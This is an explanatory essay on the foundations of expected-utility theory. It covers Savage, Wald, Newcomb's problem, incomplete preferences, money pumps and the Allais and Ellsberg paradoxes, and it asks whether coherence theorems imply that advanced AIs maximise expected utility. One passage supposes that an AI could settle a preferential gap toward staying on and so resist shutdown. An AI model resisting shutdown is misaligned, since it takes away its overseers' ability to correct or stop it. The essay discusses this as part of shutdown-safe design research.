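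Savage needs six axioms:

- Preferences between acts are complete and transitive.
- States in which two acts have the same outcome make no difference to which act is better (the sure-thing principle).
- The agent ranks outcomes in the same order whatever the state.
- Which event the agent would rather bet on doesn't depend on the prize.
- The agent isn't indifferent between everything.
- The agent can divide the states into events so unlikely that changing the outcome in any one of them, however drastically, never reverses a strict preference.

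Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy all six axioms ranks acts by expected utility. Those preferences determine exactly one set of probabilities, and also the utilities, apart from the choice of scale.

The theorem depends on preferences that hardly anyone has. Suppose Caroline's prize is a convertible, which she would enjoy less in the rain. She might then bet against rain even if she thought rain slightly more likely than not. To prevent this, we have to describe the outcomes in more detail, such as "driving a convertible in the sun". But Savage's agent has preferences over *every* way of assigning outcomes to states, including an act that gives her a drive in the sun when it is raining. More detailed outcomes therefore make the axioms more plausible but the acts more absurd, which the Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes as a tension within the theory.

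Peterson's more basic objection, which crazy88 quotes, is that it is strange to define belief in terms of preference, because someone with no feelings or preferences could still think that rain was likely. The statistician Morris DeGroot avoided this problem by starting from direct judgements about which of two events is more likely. His approach gives probabilities even to people who don't care about anything, but it doesn't cover how they should choose.

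### Wald's complete class theorem

Yudkowsky considers Abraham Wald's complete class theorem the real argument for expected utility. Wald studied decision rules, which specify an agent's action after each possible observation.

Suppose you are going for a walk and can take an umbrella. A walk with the umbrella is worth 5 units of utility in any weather. Without it, a dry walk is worth 10 and a wet one 0. You will see a forecast first, and it is right 80% of the time, both on wet days and on dry ones. There are four rules you could follow:

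| Rule | Average utility if it rains | Average utility if it stays dry | Best if the chance of rain is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the umbrella | 5 | 5 | 80% or more |
| Take it if the forecast is for rain | 4 | 9 | 20% to 80% |
| Take it if the forecast is for dry weather | 1 | 6 | Never best |
| Never take it | 0 | 10 | 20% or less |

If you trust the forecast, for example, you have the umbrella on 80% of wet days, so your average on wet days is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4. Doing the opposite of the forecast is worse than trusting it in both kinds of weather, so that rule is dominated. It is also the only rule you could not justify with any probability of rain.

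Wald proved that this is no coincidence. In problems with finitely many states, observations and actions, a rule is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities, none of them zero. (He also allows rules that use a coin. Tossing one to decide between always and never taking the umbrella averages 2.5 in the rain and 7.5 in the dry, which is worse than following the forecast.)

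The reasoning is the same as for Alice's apples and oranges, with utility on wet days and utility on dry days as the two kinds of fruit. If no other rule gives you more of one without giving you less of the other, there are weights for the two that give your rule the highest weighted total. Those weights, scaled to add up to 1, are the probabilities of rain and dry weather.

An undominated rule also fits Bayes' theorem, the usual way of learning from evidence. If a forecast of rain raises your probability of rain from 50% to 80%, leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.2 × 10 = 2, so taking it is better. If a forecast of dry weather instead lowers the probability to 20%, leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 8, so leaving it is better.

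Wald's theorem comes closer than Savage's to what the reviewer described, because it links wasted opportunities to probabilities. But the reviewer's remark that such theorems generally assume no probabilities isn't quite true of it. We assumed from the start that the forecast was 80% accurate and that we should average over right and wrong forecasts. We also had to know the utilities. Wald starts with utilities and derives probabilities, the reverse of what von Neumann and Morgenstern do.

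The derived probabilities needn't be sensible either. Someone who lives in a very wet city and never takes an umbrella follows an undominated rule, because never taking one would be best if rain were rare.

### What each theorem assumes and proves

In Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, acts, states and outcomes are all propositions. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved a theorem for this version that derives both probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences between propositions, though often more than one set of each fits the same preferences. Cox's theorem derives the laws of probability from conditions on how degrees of belief fit together. One such condition is that learning A and then B should leave you with the same beliefs as learning B and then A.

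| Theorem | What it assumes | What it proves | Does it mention dominated strategies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Known probabilities, and preferences between lotteries that meet four axioms | The agent maximises expected utility for some utility function | No |
| Dutch book | One price for buying and selling each bet | The agent avoids a sure loss only if the prices obey the laws of probability | Yes, but only for bets |
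| Savage | Preferences between all possible acts that meet six axioms | The agent maximises expected utility, with a single set of probabilities | No |
| Bolker–Jeffrey | Complete, transitive and continuous preferences between propositions, plus two further axioms | The agent maximises expected utility, often for several sets of probabilities | No |
| Cox | Numerical degrees of belief that meet consistency conditions | The degrees of belief can be rescaled into probabilities | No |
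| Complete class | Utilities, and the chance of each observation in each state | A rule is undominated only if it maximises expected utility for some probabilities | Yes |

No row derives both probabilities and utilities from avoiding dominated strategies alone. The claim that no coherence theorem exists rests on a related point about completeness. The reviewer is persuaded by how many different theorems support the same conclusion, rather than by any single row, and suspects that nobody has yet found the "real" coherence theorem. Yudkowsky also gives weight to the number of results. That number is some evidence, but less than it seems, because the results are not independent. All the rows about preferences assume that the agent can compare any two options, either as an axiom or by giving every option a number.

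None of the theorems determines which probabilities to start with. One suggestion is to treat possibilities as equally likely if you have no reason to favour any of them. crazy88 repeats Peterson's objection about a traveller who knows nothing about the weather at their destination. Under this rule, the chance of rain is 1/2 if the traveller lists the possibilities as rain and no rain, but 2/3 if they list them as heavy rain, moderate rain and no rain.

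Enough evidence usually makes the starting probability less important. Suppose one person begins with a 20% chance of rain and another with 80%, and both see three independent forecasts of rain, each 80% reliable. Each forecast multiplies the odds of rain by four, so the first person's odds rise from 1:4 to 16:1 and the second's from 4:1 to 256:1. Their probabilities of rain are now about 94% and 99.6%.

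### When the act is evidence about the state

Taking an umbrella doesn't affect the weather, but in crazy88's coat example, stealing the coat affects whether the police charge you. Suppose the coat has a utility of 10, going to jail has a utility of −100, and the chance of a charge is 40% if you steal and 1% if you don't. Stealing has an expected utility of 10 − 40 = −30, and not stealing has −1. If we had used the same probability for both acts, stealing would have come out 10 units better, whatever that probability was.

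*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* therefore requires the states in a decision table to be independent of the acts. In the coat example, the states could be whether or not a guard is watching. For someone deciding whether to give up smoking, the Stanford Encyclopedia suggests using states that describe how their body would react to smoke instead of how long they will live. But to set up the table this way, we must already know which states the agent believes are independent of the acts, and Savage's theory was supposed to derive the agent's beliefs from their preferences. Jeffrey's theory avoids this problem by weighting each outcome of an act by the probability of the state *given that act*, as in the calculation with 40% and 1%.

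It isn't obvious which kind of independence matters. Stealing the coat *causes* the charge, but an act can also be a sign of a state without affecting it. The physicist William Newcomb devised the most famous example, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

In Newcomb's problem, you can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a transparent box containing $1,000. A machine called Omega has already predicted your choice. It put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Nothing you do now can change what is in the closed box.

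| | Omega predicted one box | Omega predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose Omega is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make, and count each dollar as one unit of utility. If we use the probability of each prediction given your act, as Jeffrey does, the results are:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
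- Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

Alternatively, let p be the probability that the million is already there. Your choice can't affect it, so p is the same for both acts. Taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so taking both is always worth $1,000 more.

Omega could be much less accurate than this and the two calculations would still disagree. Taking only the closed box is better on the first calculation whenever Omega is right more than 50.05% of the time.

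Three theories differ over which probability belongs in the formula for expected utility. *Evidential decision theory* uses the probability of each state given the act, so it favours one box. crazy88 sums it up as choosing the act you would be happiest to learn you had chosen. *Causal decision theory* instead uses a probability that reflects only what the act would bring about, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, so it favours both boxes. *Functional decision theory*, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed, has you choose as if you were settling the output of your whole decision procedure, wherever anyone runs it. It favours one box, since Omega predicts you by working out what that procedure will do. Isaacs and Levinstein (2023) think evidential decision theory is flawed, but in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* they use its agreement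 with functional decision theory to argue that Newcomb's problem doesn't reveal the flaw. Functional decision theory has had little success among academic philosophers. *On Functional Decision Theory*, the published report of a philosopher who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, explains why and argues that the theory is wrong.

Nozick found that nearly everyone thought the answer was obvious, but that they divided almost evenly over what it was. People who take one box like to ask the others why they aren't rich. A medical case in crazy88's FAQ makes trouble for the evidential side. Chewing gum helps to prevent throat abscesses, but a certain gene causes abscesses and also makes people chew gum. Suppose half the population has the gene, and that 90% of carriers chew gum but only 10% of everyone else does. The risks of an abscess are:

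| | Chews gum | Doesn't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Has the gene | 80% | 90% |
| Doesn't have the gene | 10% | 20% |
| Whole population | 73% | 27% |

Gum lowers everyone's risk by 10 percentage points. Yet chewers get far more abscesses, because 90% of them have the gene. If you go by the probability of an abscess given that you chew, you will refuse the gum. One defence of evidential decision theory is that the gene must work by giving people a craving. You already know whether you have the craving, so chewing gives you no further evidence about the gene. But crazy88 notes that in some versions of Newcomb's problem the same defence leads people to take both boxes, so the theory loses the strongest point in its favour.

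Newcomb's problem also matters for the arguments about waste. If the states are defined by what Omega has put in the closed box, taking only that box is a dominated act, because taking both gets you $1,000 more in either state. Yudkowsky, who argues for expected utility because the alternative is to follow dominated strategies, takes one box. He can do so consistently only if the rule against dominated acts doesn't apply when a state depends on your decision procedure. A causal decision theorist would say that the rule does apply, because the contents of the box are already fixed when you choose.

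## Must a rational agent be able to compare any two options?

Most of the arguments for expected utility assume completeness, the axiom that an agent either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. Economists have questioned this since at least 1962, when Robert Aumann worked out a utility theory without it. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, holds that rationality doesn't require complete preferences, and therefore doesn't require transitive ones either. (If you find A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, but have never weighed A against C, transitivity would force you to have a view about them.)

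Mandler (2025) explains in *Incomplete Preferences, Global and Local* that people can fail to compare two options because they find more than one utility function reasonable. Someone with two job offers might see two sensible ways to weigh salary against free time, one favouring each job, and so never judge which job is better overall.

On LessWrong, the best-known challenge to completeness is *There are no coherence theorems*, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley.

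### Two ways of having no preference

Suppose Clara can have either a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither to the other. Thornley suggests testing whether she is indifferent by improving one of them slightly. If we add a dollar to the egg, she may still have no preference. Suppose she instead has to choose between two pots that each contain ten one-dollar bills. Again she has no preference, but if we add a dollar to one pot she will prefer that one, and if we take a dollar out of it she will prefer the other.

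Clara is indifferent between the pots, because any change in their value breaks the tie. She has a *preferential gap* between the egg (A) and the album (B), meaning that neither A ≽ B nor B ≽ A holds. Completeness rules out such gaps.

No utility function fits Clara's preferences. The album would need the same utility as the egg and as the egg with a dollar, but she prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone.

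Clara has to take something, but if she sometimes takes the egg and sometimes the album, we can't tell whether she is indifferent or has a gap. Thornley points out that people can pick arbitrarily in both cases. To distinguish them, we would have to see whether an extra dollar changes what she does. Even if she has a gap, a large enough sum might give her a preference. Clara could have no preference when the egg comes with $1 and a clear one when it comes with $100,000, though the definition of a gap doesn't require that any sum be enough.

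### What the theorems don't cover

Thornley's target is an argument that he finds in many papers and posts on AI safety:

1. Coherence theorems show that an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced AIs will not follow dominated strategies.
3. So we will be able to represent sufficiently advanced AIs as maximising expected utility.

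Thornley rejects the first premise. Of the results people cite, only Dutch book arguments and Wald's complete class theorem mention dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments constrain only beliefs, and Wald's theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences.

Wald's theorem comes closest, but it doesn't apply to Clara. The umbrella example depended on giving every rule one number for wet days and another for dry days. If the prizes were eggs and albums, Clara would have no such numbers, so we couldn't derive probabilities from the rule she followed.

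Money pumps are the obvious way to supply the missing argument for completeness. Gustafsson's pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so they can't be used to defend it. Defenders of expected utility therefore need a separate pump for completeness.

### A money pump for completeness

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested one in 1997. Clara starts with the egg and a dollar, and a trader tells her in advance about two offers:

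1. She can swap the egg and the dollar for the album.
2. If she does, she can then swap the album for the egg, without the dollar.

She doesn't prefer the egg and the dollar to the album, so she might accept the first offer. She doesn't prefer the album to the egg, so she might accept the second. She would then have the egg she started with and be a dollar poorer, even though she knew what was coming.

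Clara might lose the dollar, but her preferences don't force her to. The pizza eater would have had to act against a preference to refuse a swap, whereas Clara can refuse either offer without doing so. If she refuses the first, she keeps the egg and the dollar. If she refuses only the second, she keeps the album. She doesn't prefer any other available outcome to either of these.

One reader of Thornley's post thought this made little difference. The reader argued that whenever Clara can't compare two goods, a trader can swap them in whichever direction completes the money pump, and she presumably won't object because she has no preference. This works on anyone who accepts every swap that isn't a change for the worse. But having no preference doesn't commit Clara to swapping on request, and she has an obvious reason to refuse a swap that would complete the pump.

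### Remembering what you turned down

Thornley turns that reason into a general policy of never choosing an option you like less than one you have already turned down. Once Clara has given up the egg and the dollar, the policy rules out taking the egg without the dollar, so she keeps the album.

Thornley proves that the policy never makes Clara act against her preferences if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows in advance what the trader will offer, and she can work backwards from what she would choose later. The policy would be less attractive if it sometimes made her act against them.

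- At least one of Y and Z is not worse than X. If both were worse, she would have seen that coming and taken X.
- The policy goes against a preference only if it rules out one of them, say Z, and she likes the remaining option, Y, even less.
- It rules out Z only if she prefers X to Z. So she prefers X to Z and Z to Y, and by transitivity she prefers X to Y.
- Y and Z are then both worse than X, which contradicts the first step.

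The same reasoning applies when there are more options. Anything worse than a forbidden option is also forbidden, so Clara never has to give up a forbidden option for a worse one that the policy allows.

Clara needs to know what is coming, though. Suppose she swaps the egg and the dollar for the album, and the trader then unexpectedly takes back the album and offers her either the egg alone or nothing. Both are worse than what she gave up, so she can't follow the policy. Thornley would blame the loss on her lack of information instead of her preferences. That is a good answer to whether Clara is rational, but it is less helpful for predicting what an AI will do, since an AI may often face offers it didn't expect. Thornley has told a reader that he has become less confident of the assumption in that context.

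A reader also objected that Thornley's argument could apply to a rock. Nobody can exploit a rock, but only because it has no preferences, and this hardly refutes the idea that capable agents maximise expected utility. Another reader gave the example of an agent that wants apples and bananas but has no fixed rate of exchange between them. It prefers one basket to another only if the first has more of one fruit and no less of the other. Unlike a rock, this agent will work hard to get more fruit, and if it also follows Thornley's policy, it won't trade its way to a basket worse than one it gave up.

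An agent with gaps in its preferences doesn't have to turn down free money either. Someone who can't compare an apple with a banana may still gladly swap the apple for a banana and $10,000.

### Should past offers count?

In a further argument, Gustafsson tries to turn Chang's pump into one that *forces* a loss. *There are no coherence theorems* explains in a note that this argument depends on two principles. One is the assumption he used against the pizza eater's plan, that only what can still happen matters. The other is that any irrational series of choices includes at least one irrational choice.

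Once Clara has the album, she can no longer get the egg and the dollar together. By the first principle, the fact that she used to have both is irrelevant, so it can't be irrational for her to take the egg alone. But accepting both offers is irrational, because it costs her a dollar for nothing. Since the second choice isn't irrational, the first must be. Clara therefore has to keep the egg and the dollar whenever the alternative is a later choice between the album and the egg alone. Gustafsson uses this requirement to build a longer series of offers in which a person with a gap can't avoid a loss by choosing rationally at each step.

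Clara can still escape by following Thornley's policy, but she then breaks the first principle, because she lets a past offer affect her present choice.

Oddly, the principle implies that Clara could rationally take the album if the trader made only the first offer, but not if the trader also made a second offer that she had no intention of accepting. Gustafsson could reply that her intention is worth little if there would be nothing wrong with changing her mind. But she can keep to it without doing anything she disprefers, unlike a pizza eater who has resolved to refuse mushrooms and still wants them. Clara has to choose between the album and the egg somehow, and remembering the dollar seems at least as good a method as tossing a coin.

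Thornley adds that predictions about AI need a stronger premise than Gustafsson's. Even if taking past offers into account were irrational, an AI might do so anyway. To predict that advanced AIs will have complete preferences, we would have to show that they will ignore offers they have turned down.

### A committee with vetoes

The researcher John Wentworth once thought that incomplete preferences were harmless. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), he argued that we can treat an unexploitable agent with incomplete preferences as a committee whose members each have a utility function. The committee prefers one option to another only when all members agree. Clara, for instance, might be a committee of a collector and a sentimentalist.

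The committee also gives a natural answer to a puzzle about gambles. Suppose a coin toss has determined what is in two closed boxes:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left box | Egg and $1 | Album and $1 |
| Right box | Album | Egg |

Clara has no preference between the contents of the two boxes, however the coin lands. But the left box gives her the same chances of an egg or an album as the right one, plus a dollar. Tomi Francis and Gustafsson argue in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* that in cases like this she has to prefer the left box. Every member of her committee would agree, whatever utilities they give the egg and the album.

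Wentworth later changed his mind about whether such a committee wastes anything. He credits Nate Soares, who wrote up an exchange between them as *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. Soares's idea was that the members would do better if they made contracts with one another. John Wentworth and David Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, develop this with an example in which the two of them have to share a pizza:

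| | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David can each veto a swap. John would veto swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David would veto swapping anchovy for pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, even though both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that they start with mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and an 80% chance that they start with anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. They could agree beforehand to give up some of their vetoes:

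| Agreement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's expected utility | John's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 20% | 80% | 0% | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Only John gives his up | 0% | 100% | 0% | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Only David gives his up | 20% | 0% | 80% | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Both give them up | 0% | 20% | 80% | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| John gives his up, and David has a 1 in 4 chance of giving his up | 0% | 80% | 20% | 2.8 | 1.4 |

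David won't agree to give up both vetoes outright, because his chance of anchovy would fall too far. The random contract in the last row solves this by keeping the chance of anchovy at 80% and replacing the 20% chance of mushroom with a 20% chance of pepperoni, so both of them gain.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that a contract of this kind is possible whenever an agent prefers one option to another and can't compare a third with either. Clara's album is such a third option, since she can't compare it with the egg alone or with the egg plus a dollar. They show that if an agent has no trio of options like this, a utility function fits its preferences well enough for practical purposes. They conclude that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to commit themselves to more complete ones.

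They offer this as a sketch and acknowledge its problems. John and David are short-sighted when they trade, because each vetoes any trade that is immediately worse for him, but far-sighted when they write contracts. This could make sense if a designer, or evolution, had shaped their preferences in advance. The contract also depends on them agreeing on which offers are likely. If David expected far more offers of pepperoni than John did, there might be no odds they would both accept.

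One reader noticed that the contract improves John and David's chances without guaranteeing a better result. If the two offers came one after the other, John would let them swap mushroom for anchovy, but David would still have a 3 in 4 chance of being able to veto the pepperoni. If he vetoed it, John would be worse off than if they had kept the mushroom pizza.

In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley accepts that committees with short-sighted vetoes follow dominated strategies, but he objects that an agent with incomplete preferences doesn't have to make decisions that way.

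### Choosing between whole plans

If John and David had the mushroom pizza and knew both offers were coming, they could plan to accept both. Thornley's policy, as he words it, doesn't require this, because when they decide to keep the mushroom pizza, they haven't yet turned down any pepperoni.

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Sami Petersen (2023) proposes a rule that covers this case as well as Chang's pump. The agent compares complete plans instead of single swaps and rejects any plan it likes less than another available one. If several plans remain, the agent avoids any that were already worse than another plan at an earlier stage. Keeping the mushroom pizza is worse than accepting both swaps, so John and David would reject that plan.

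Petersen proves that an agent that follows this rule never carries out a plan that it likes less than another it could have chosen. The result holds whether the agent makes a new plan at each step or works backwards from the end. It also holds when outcomes depend on chance, with one restriction for agents that keep making new plans. The agent's preferences don't have to be transitive, as long as they never run in a circle that includes a strict preference. Bradley uses the same condition.

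The pizza table shows that Wentworth and Lorell are still partly right. Among the first four agreements, keeping both vetoes is not dominated, because none of the other three is better for both John and David. It becomes dominated once they can also use a random draw. Every agreement that remains undominated then gives the highest total for *some* way of weighting their utilities, by the same geometry as in Wald's theorem. If David's count double, for example, the random contract scores 2 × 2.8 + 1.4 = 7, which no other agreement beats, while keeping both vetoes scores 6.4.

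An observer could therefore describe the committee as maximising expected utility once it has chosen a plan. But its preferences don't determine the weights, so it could equally have chosen a plan that fits different weights. One reader of Thornley's post suggested thinking of such an agent as rolling a die to pick a utility function before the game and then playing by it.

This raises the worry that an agent with gaps in its preferences will end up behaving like one without them. After Clara gives up the egg and the dollar for the album, she refuses to take the egg alone, as if she preferred the album. Petersen answers with a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will end up there, but it still doesn't prefer the hay to the water. Petersen also considers agents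 that run into choices they had never thought of. The agent's past decisions fill none of its gaps if these choices involve no new options, and can fill some but never all of them if they do.

A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that the agent merely settles everything at the start, when it picks a plan. That seems to describe correctly what the agent will do from then on, but Petersen argues that it could have picked another plan without going against any preference. The difference may not matter much to Clara, but it matters for Thornley's project of using preferential gaps to design an AI that lets people shut it down. An AI that had settled such a gap in favour of staying on, even arbitrarily, might have a reason to resist shutdown.

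Another argument for completeness appeals to simplicity. One LessWrong commenter claims that for any capable agent with gaps in its preferences, someone could build a similarly capable agent with complete preferences, which wouldn't need a special rule to avoid bad choices. This is some reason to expect complete preferences in AIs, if the way people build them favours simplicity, but it gives Clara no reason to think she is making a mistake about the egg.

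### Theorem or argument

Thornley's title, "There are no coherence theorems", annoyed some readers. One called it plainly wrong, because the theorems exist and are relevant to whether agents are coherent. This reader argued that nobody would deny that there are impossibility theorems about voting just because Arrow's conditions might not hold in practice. The reader would call any result a coherence theorem if it proves that an agent that follows certain principles has a certain property. Thornley replied that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem counts on this definition, but that the first premise of the argument about AI is still false.

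Whether we call something a theorem or an argument affects what someone can reasonably deny. If a theorem showed that everyone with gaps is liable to follow a dominated strategy, then anyone who claimed to have gaps and avoid such strategies would be making a mathematical error. If it is an argument, they can reject a premise. Chang's pump proves that Clara will lose money in some series of trades *if* she accepts every swap that isn't for the worse. But people disagree about whether a rational person or an advanced AI would accept all those swaps, and the proof doesn't help with that.

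The same reader doubted that many people believed the claim Thornley was attacking, since a powerful AI could violate the axioms in one trivial choice that never came up, without this affecting anything it did. Thornley answered that he was attacking a more modest claim than the reader supposed, namely that for every agent we can't represent as maximising expected utility, there is at least one *possible* situation in which it would follow a dominated strategy. Yudkowsky's essay does make a claim of this kind. Clara is a counterexample to it if she knows which offers are coming and chooses between them by Petersen's rule.

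## Must a choice ignore what both options share?

Maximising expected utility requires preferences that satisfy independence, as well as the ability to compare any two options. Independence means that giving both options the same chance of some third outcome doesn't change which one a person prefers. Many people's choices violate this condition when large sums are at stake, and some philosophers and economists think they are right to choose this way.

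### The Allais gambles

The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known example in 1953. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* has a simplified version with two separate choices:

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Choice 1 | $1 million for certain | 90% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |
| Choice 2 | 50% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing | 45% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |

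Most people pick 1A and 2B, and each pick seems sensible on its own. But Choice 2 is a 50% chance of facing Choice 1 and otherwise getting nothing, so anyone whose preferences satisfy independence has to pick A both times or B both times.

No utility function fits the usual answers. Let winning nothing have utility 0, $1 million have utility 1, and $5 million have utility 1 + x.

- Preferring 1A to 1B requires 1 > 0.9(1 + x), so x is less than 1/9.
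- Preferring 2B to 2A requires 0.45(1 + x) > 0.5, so x is more than 1/9.

Diminishing returns can't explain this, because the proof allows x to be as small as you like. Yudkowsky advises picturing how much the first million would improve your life and how much the next four million would improve it further. He recommends picking B both times if the second improvement is at least a ninth of the first, and A both times otherwise.

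In Allais's own version, the part that the options share is easier to see. Imagine a draw from 100 numbered tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| 3B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| 4A | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| 4B | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

People tend to pick 3A over 3B and 4B over 4A. If you cover the last column, the two pairs of options are identical. Under Savage's sure-thing principle, replacing the $1 million in that column with nothing should never reverse your preference.

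Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, asked 95 people to choose between smaller imaginary prizes. Of them, 80% preferred 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000. But 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000, which is the same choice with both chances divided by four.

Later research has found the pattern less reliable than its fame suggests. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, compared 81 experiments. The pattern was likely with large imaginary prizes, but in some designs it tended to reverse. McGranaghan and colleagues (2024) suspect that random error produces much of the pattern in the version where the chances are divided. Dividing the chances brings the two options closer in value, so a careless answer is more likely to be wrong. When they asked 900 people to value gambles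 instead of choosing between them, they found no systematic preference of this kind. These results bear on how many people have Allais's preferences, but they don't settle whether having them is a mistake.

### Ellsberg's urn

In Daniel Ellsberg's example, many people's preferences also violate the sure-thing principle, but the problem is with the probabilities, not the utilities. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. You win $100 if you bet correctly on the colour of one ball drawn from it. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". If the ball is yellow, both bets in the first pair lose and both in the second pair win, so yellow shouldn't affect either preference.

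The chance of red is one third. If you prefer red to black, you must think the chance of black is less than a third. If you prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", you must think the chance of yellow is less than a third. These beliefs can't both be true, because black and yellow together have a chance of two thirds.

People seem to avoid bets with unknown odds. Buchak's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theory that permits this by replacing probabilities with weights that needn't add up the way probabilities do. For example, someone could give black and yellow a weight of 1/9 each but "black or yellow" a weight of 2/3.

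### Disappointment and avoidable risk

We can defend the usual answers to the Allais gambles without giving up expected utility. Someone who picks 1B and loses gets nothing and knows they turned down a certain million. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* suggests including this in the outcome, describing it as "£0 and considerable frustration". Someone who loses after picking 2B has less reason to be frustrated, since they were more likely than not to get nothing.

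How much frustration it would take to make 1B the worse option depends on the value of the extra $4 million. Suppose the extra money is worth 0.2 on the scale above, and frustration reduces the value of winning nothing by d. Then 1B is worth 0.9 × 1.2 − 0.1d, or 1.08 − 0.1d, which is below 1 only if d is more than 0.8. The person would have to mind the frustration almost as much as they would enjoy a first million. If the extra money were worth only 0.12, any frustration above 0.08 would be enough. So disappointment is a good explanation for people who find Choice 1 close, but a strained one for people who would otherwise much prefer the gamble.

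Yudkowsky considers a related excuse, that certainty itself is worth something. He agrees that it helps people make plans and that feelings about odds matter. But his gambles take place within a minute, which leaves no time to plan, and he thinks it unwise to give up a chance of $5 million for a minute's comfort. That is a fair answer about comfort, but it doesn't address regret, which could last for years.

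To rule out feelings altogether, Schwarz imagines making the choice near the end of your life. The draw will take place after your death, and the money will go to your children, who will never hear about the gamble. Someone who likes predictable results might still give the usual answers. *On The Independence Axiom*, a recent LessWrong post by a user called Ihor, argues for dropping the condition. A commenter there proposed a similar test, using a gift to charity whose result you never learn. Elliott Thornley, who raised the point about disappointment there, didn't know of any such study. One reader said they would still give the usual answers because the charity they had in mind badly needed the first million, but that would be a reason to pick the safer option both times.

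Schwarz includes the risk in the outcome, as "£0 and incurred avoidable risk". The usual answers then fit a utility function, but so could any others, since we can always suppose that someone wants to choose exactly as they do. Ihor objects that independence then can't show that anyone's choices are irrational. If outcomes are only sums of money, the condition does rule out some choices, but people violate it. Schwarz replies that many respectable theories can only be tested together with other assumptions. For instance, if we know that two chess players want to win, we can tell when one of them has made a bad move. Similarly, if we had independent evidence of how much someone minded risk, we could tell when they had made a bad choice.

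### The two-penny switch

Yudkowsky expects anyone who violates independence to waste something, and he shows how with an example. A switch has two positions, A and B, and is now at A. In a minute he will toss a coin. If it lands heads, you get nothing, and if it lands tails, you get 1A or 1B, depending on the switch's position.

Before the toss, you in effect face Choice 2. You prefer 2B, so you pay a penny to move the switch to B. The coin lands tails. You now face Choice 1 and prefer the certain million, so you pay another penny to move the switch back.

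| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | Nothing | $1 million |
| Move it, and move it back after tails | Nothing, minus 1 cent | $1 million, minus 2 cents |

You would have done better to leave the switch alone, however the coin landed.

### Seeing the second penny coming

If you know about both offers, you can work out that you would move the switch back after tails. The first penny would buy you nothing, so you don't pay it. You keep your money but end up with 2A, although you prefer 2B.

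In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson describes a pump that also works on people who look ahead. In the switch version, the switch starts at B, and before the toss you can pay a penny to lock it there. If you don't pay and the coin lands tails, you can move it to A for free.

You know that you would move it to A after tails. Refusing to pay therefore gives you 2A, while paying gives you 2B minus a penny, so you pay. But you could have had 2B for nothing by refusing the lock and then leaving the switch where it was, so you end up a penny worse off whatever happens. To get from this pump to the full independence axiom, Gustafsson also has to assume completeness. He builds a similar but longer pump that works against the usual answers to both Allais's own gambles and Ellsberg's urn.

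Such a person pays to get rid of an option they could keep for free. They would also pay to avoid free information. Suppose they can set the switch only once, before the toss or after seeing how the coin landed. If they wait, they will choose A, so they would rather set it before the toss. People sometimes have good reasons to restrict their own choices, as when someone on a diet doesn't keep biscuits in the house. But the dieter thinks that wanting the biscuits later would be a mistake, while the Allais chooser doesn't think it is a mistake to want the certain million after tails, so the Allais chooser's restriction is harder to justify.

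### Keeping to the plan

In 1988 Peter Hammond derived independence from two principles. The first is that you carry out the plans you make. The second is that you choose only on the basis of what can still happen. Clara broke the second principle when she took account of the dollar she had turned down. Suppose you would pick 1A if someone offered you Choice 1 on its own. The second principle requires you to pick it after the coin lands tails too, and the first requires you to have already planned to. So you must favour 2A before the toss.

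Ihor points out that you can keep the first principle and drop the second. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended this position, called *resolute choice*, in a 1990 book. A resolute person compares whole plans before the toss, decides on B, refuses to pay for the lock and leaves the switch alone after tails. They get 2B, as they wanted, and lose nothing to the trader. The drawback is that after tails they turn down a certain million for a gamble they would otherwise refuse.

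Gustafsson finds six accounts of how making a plan could have this effect, and objects to all of them:

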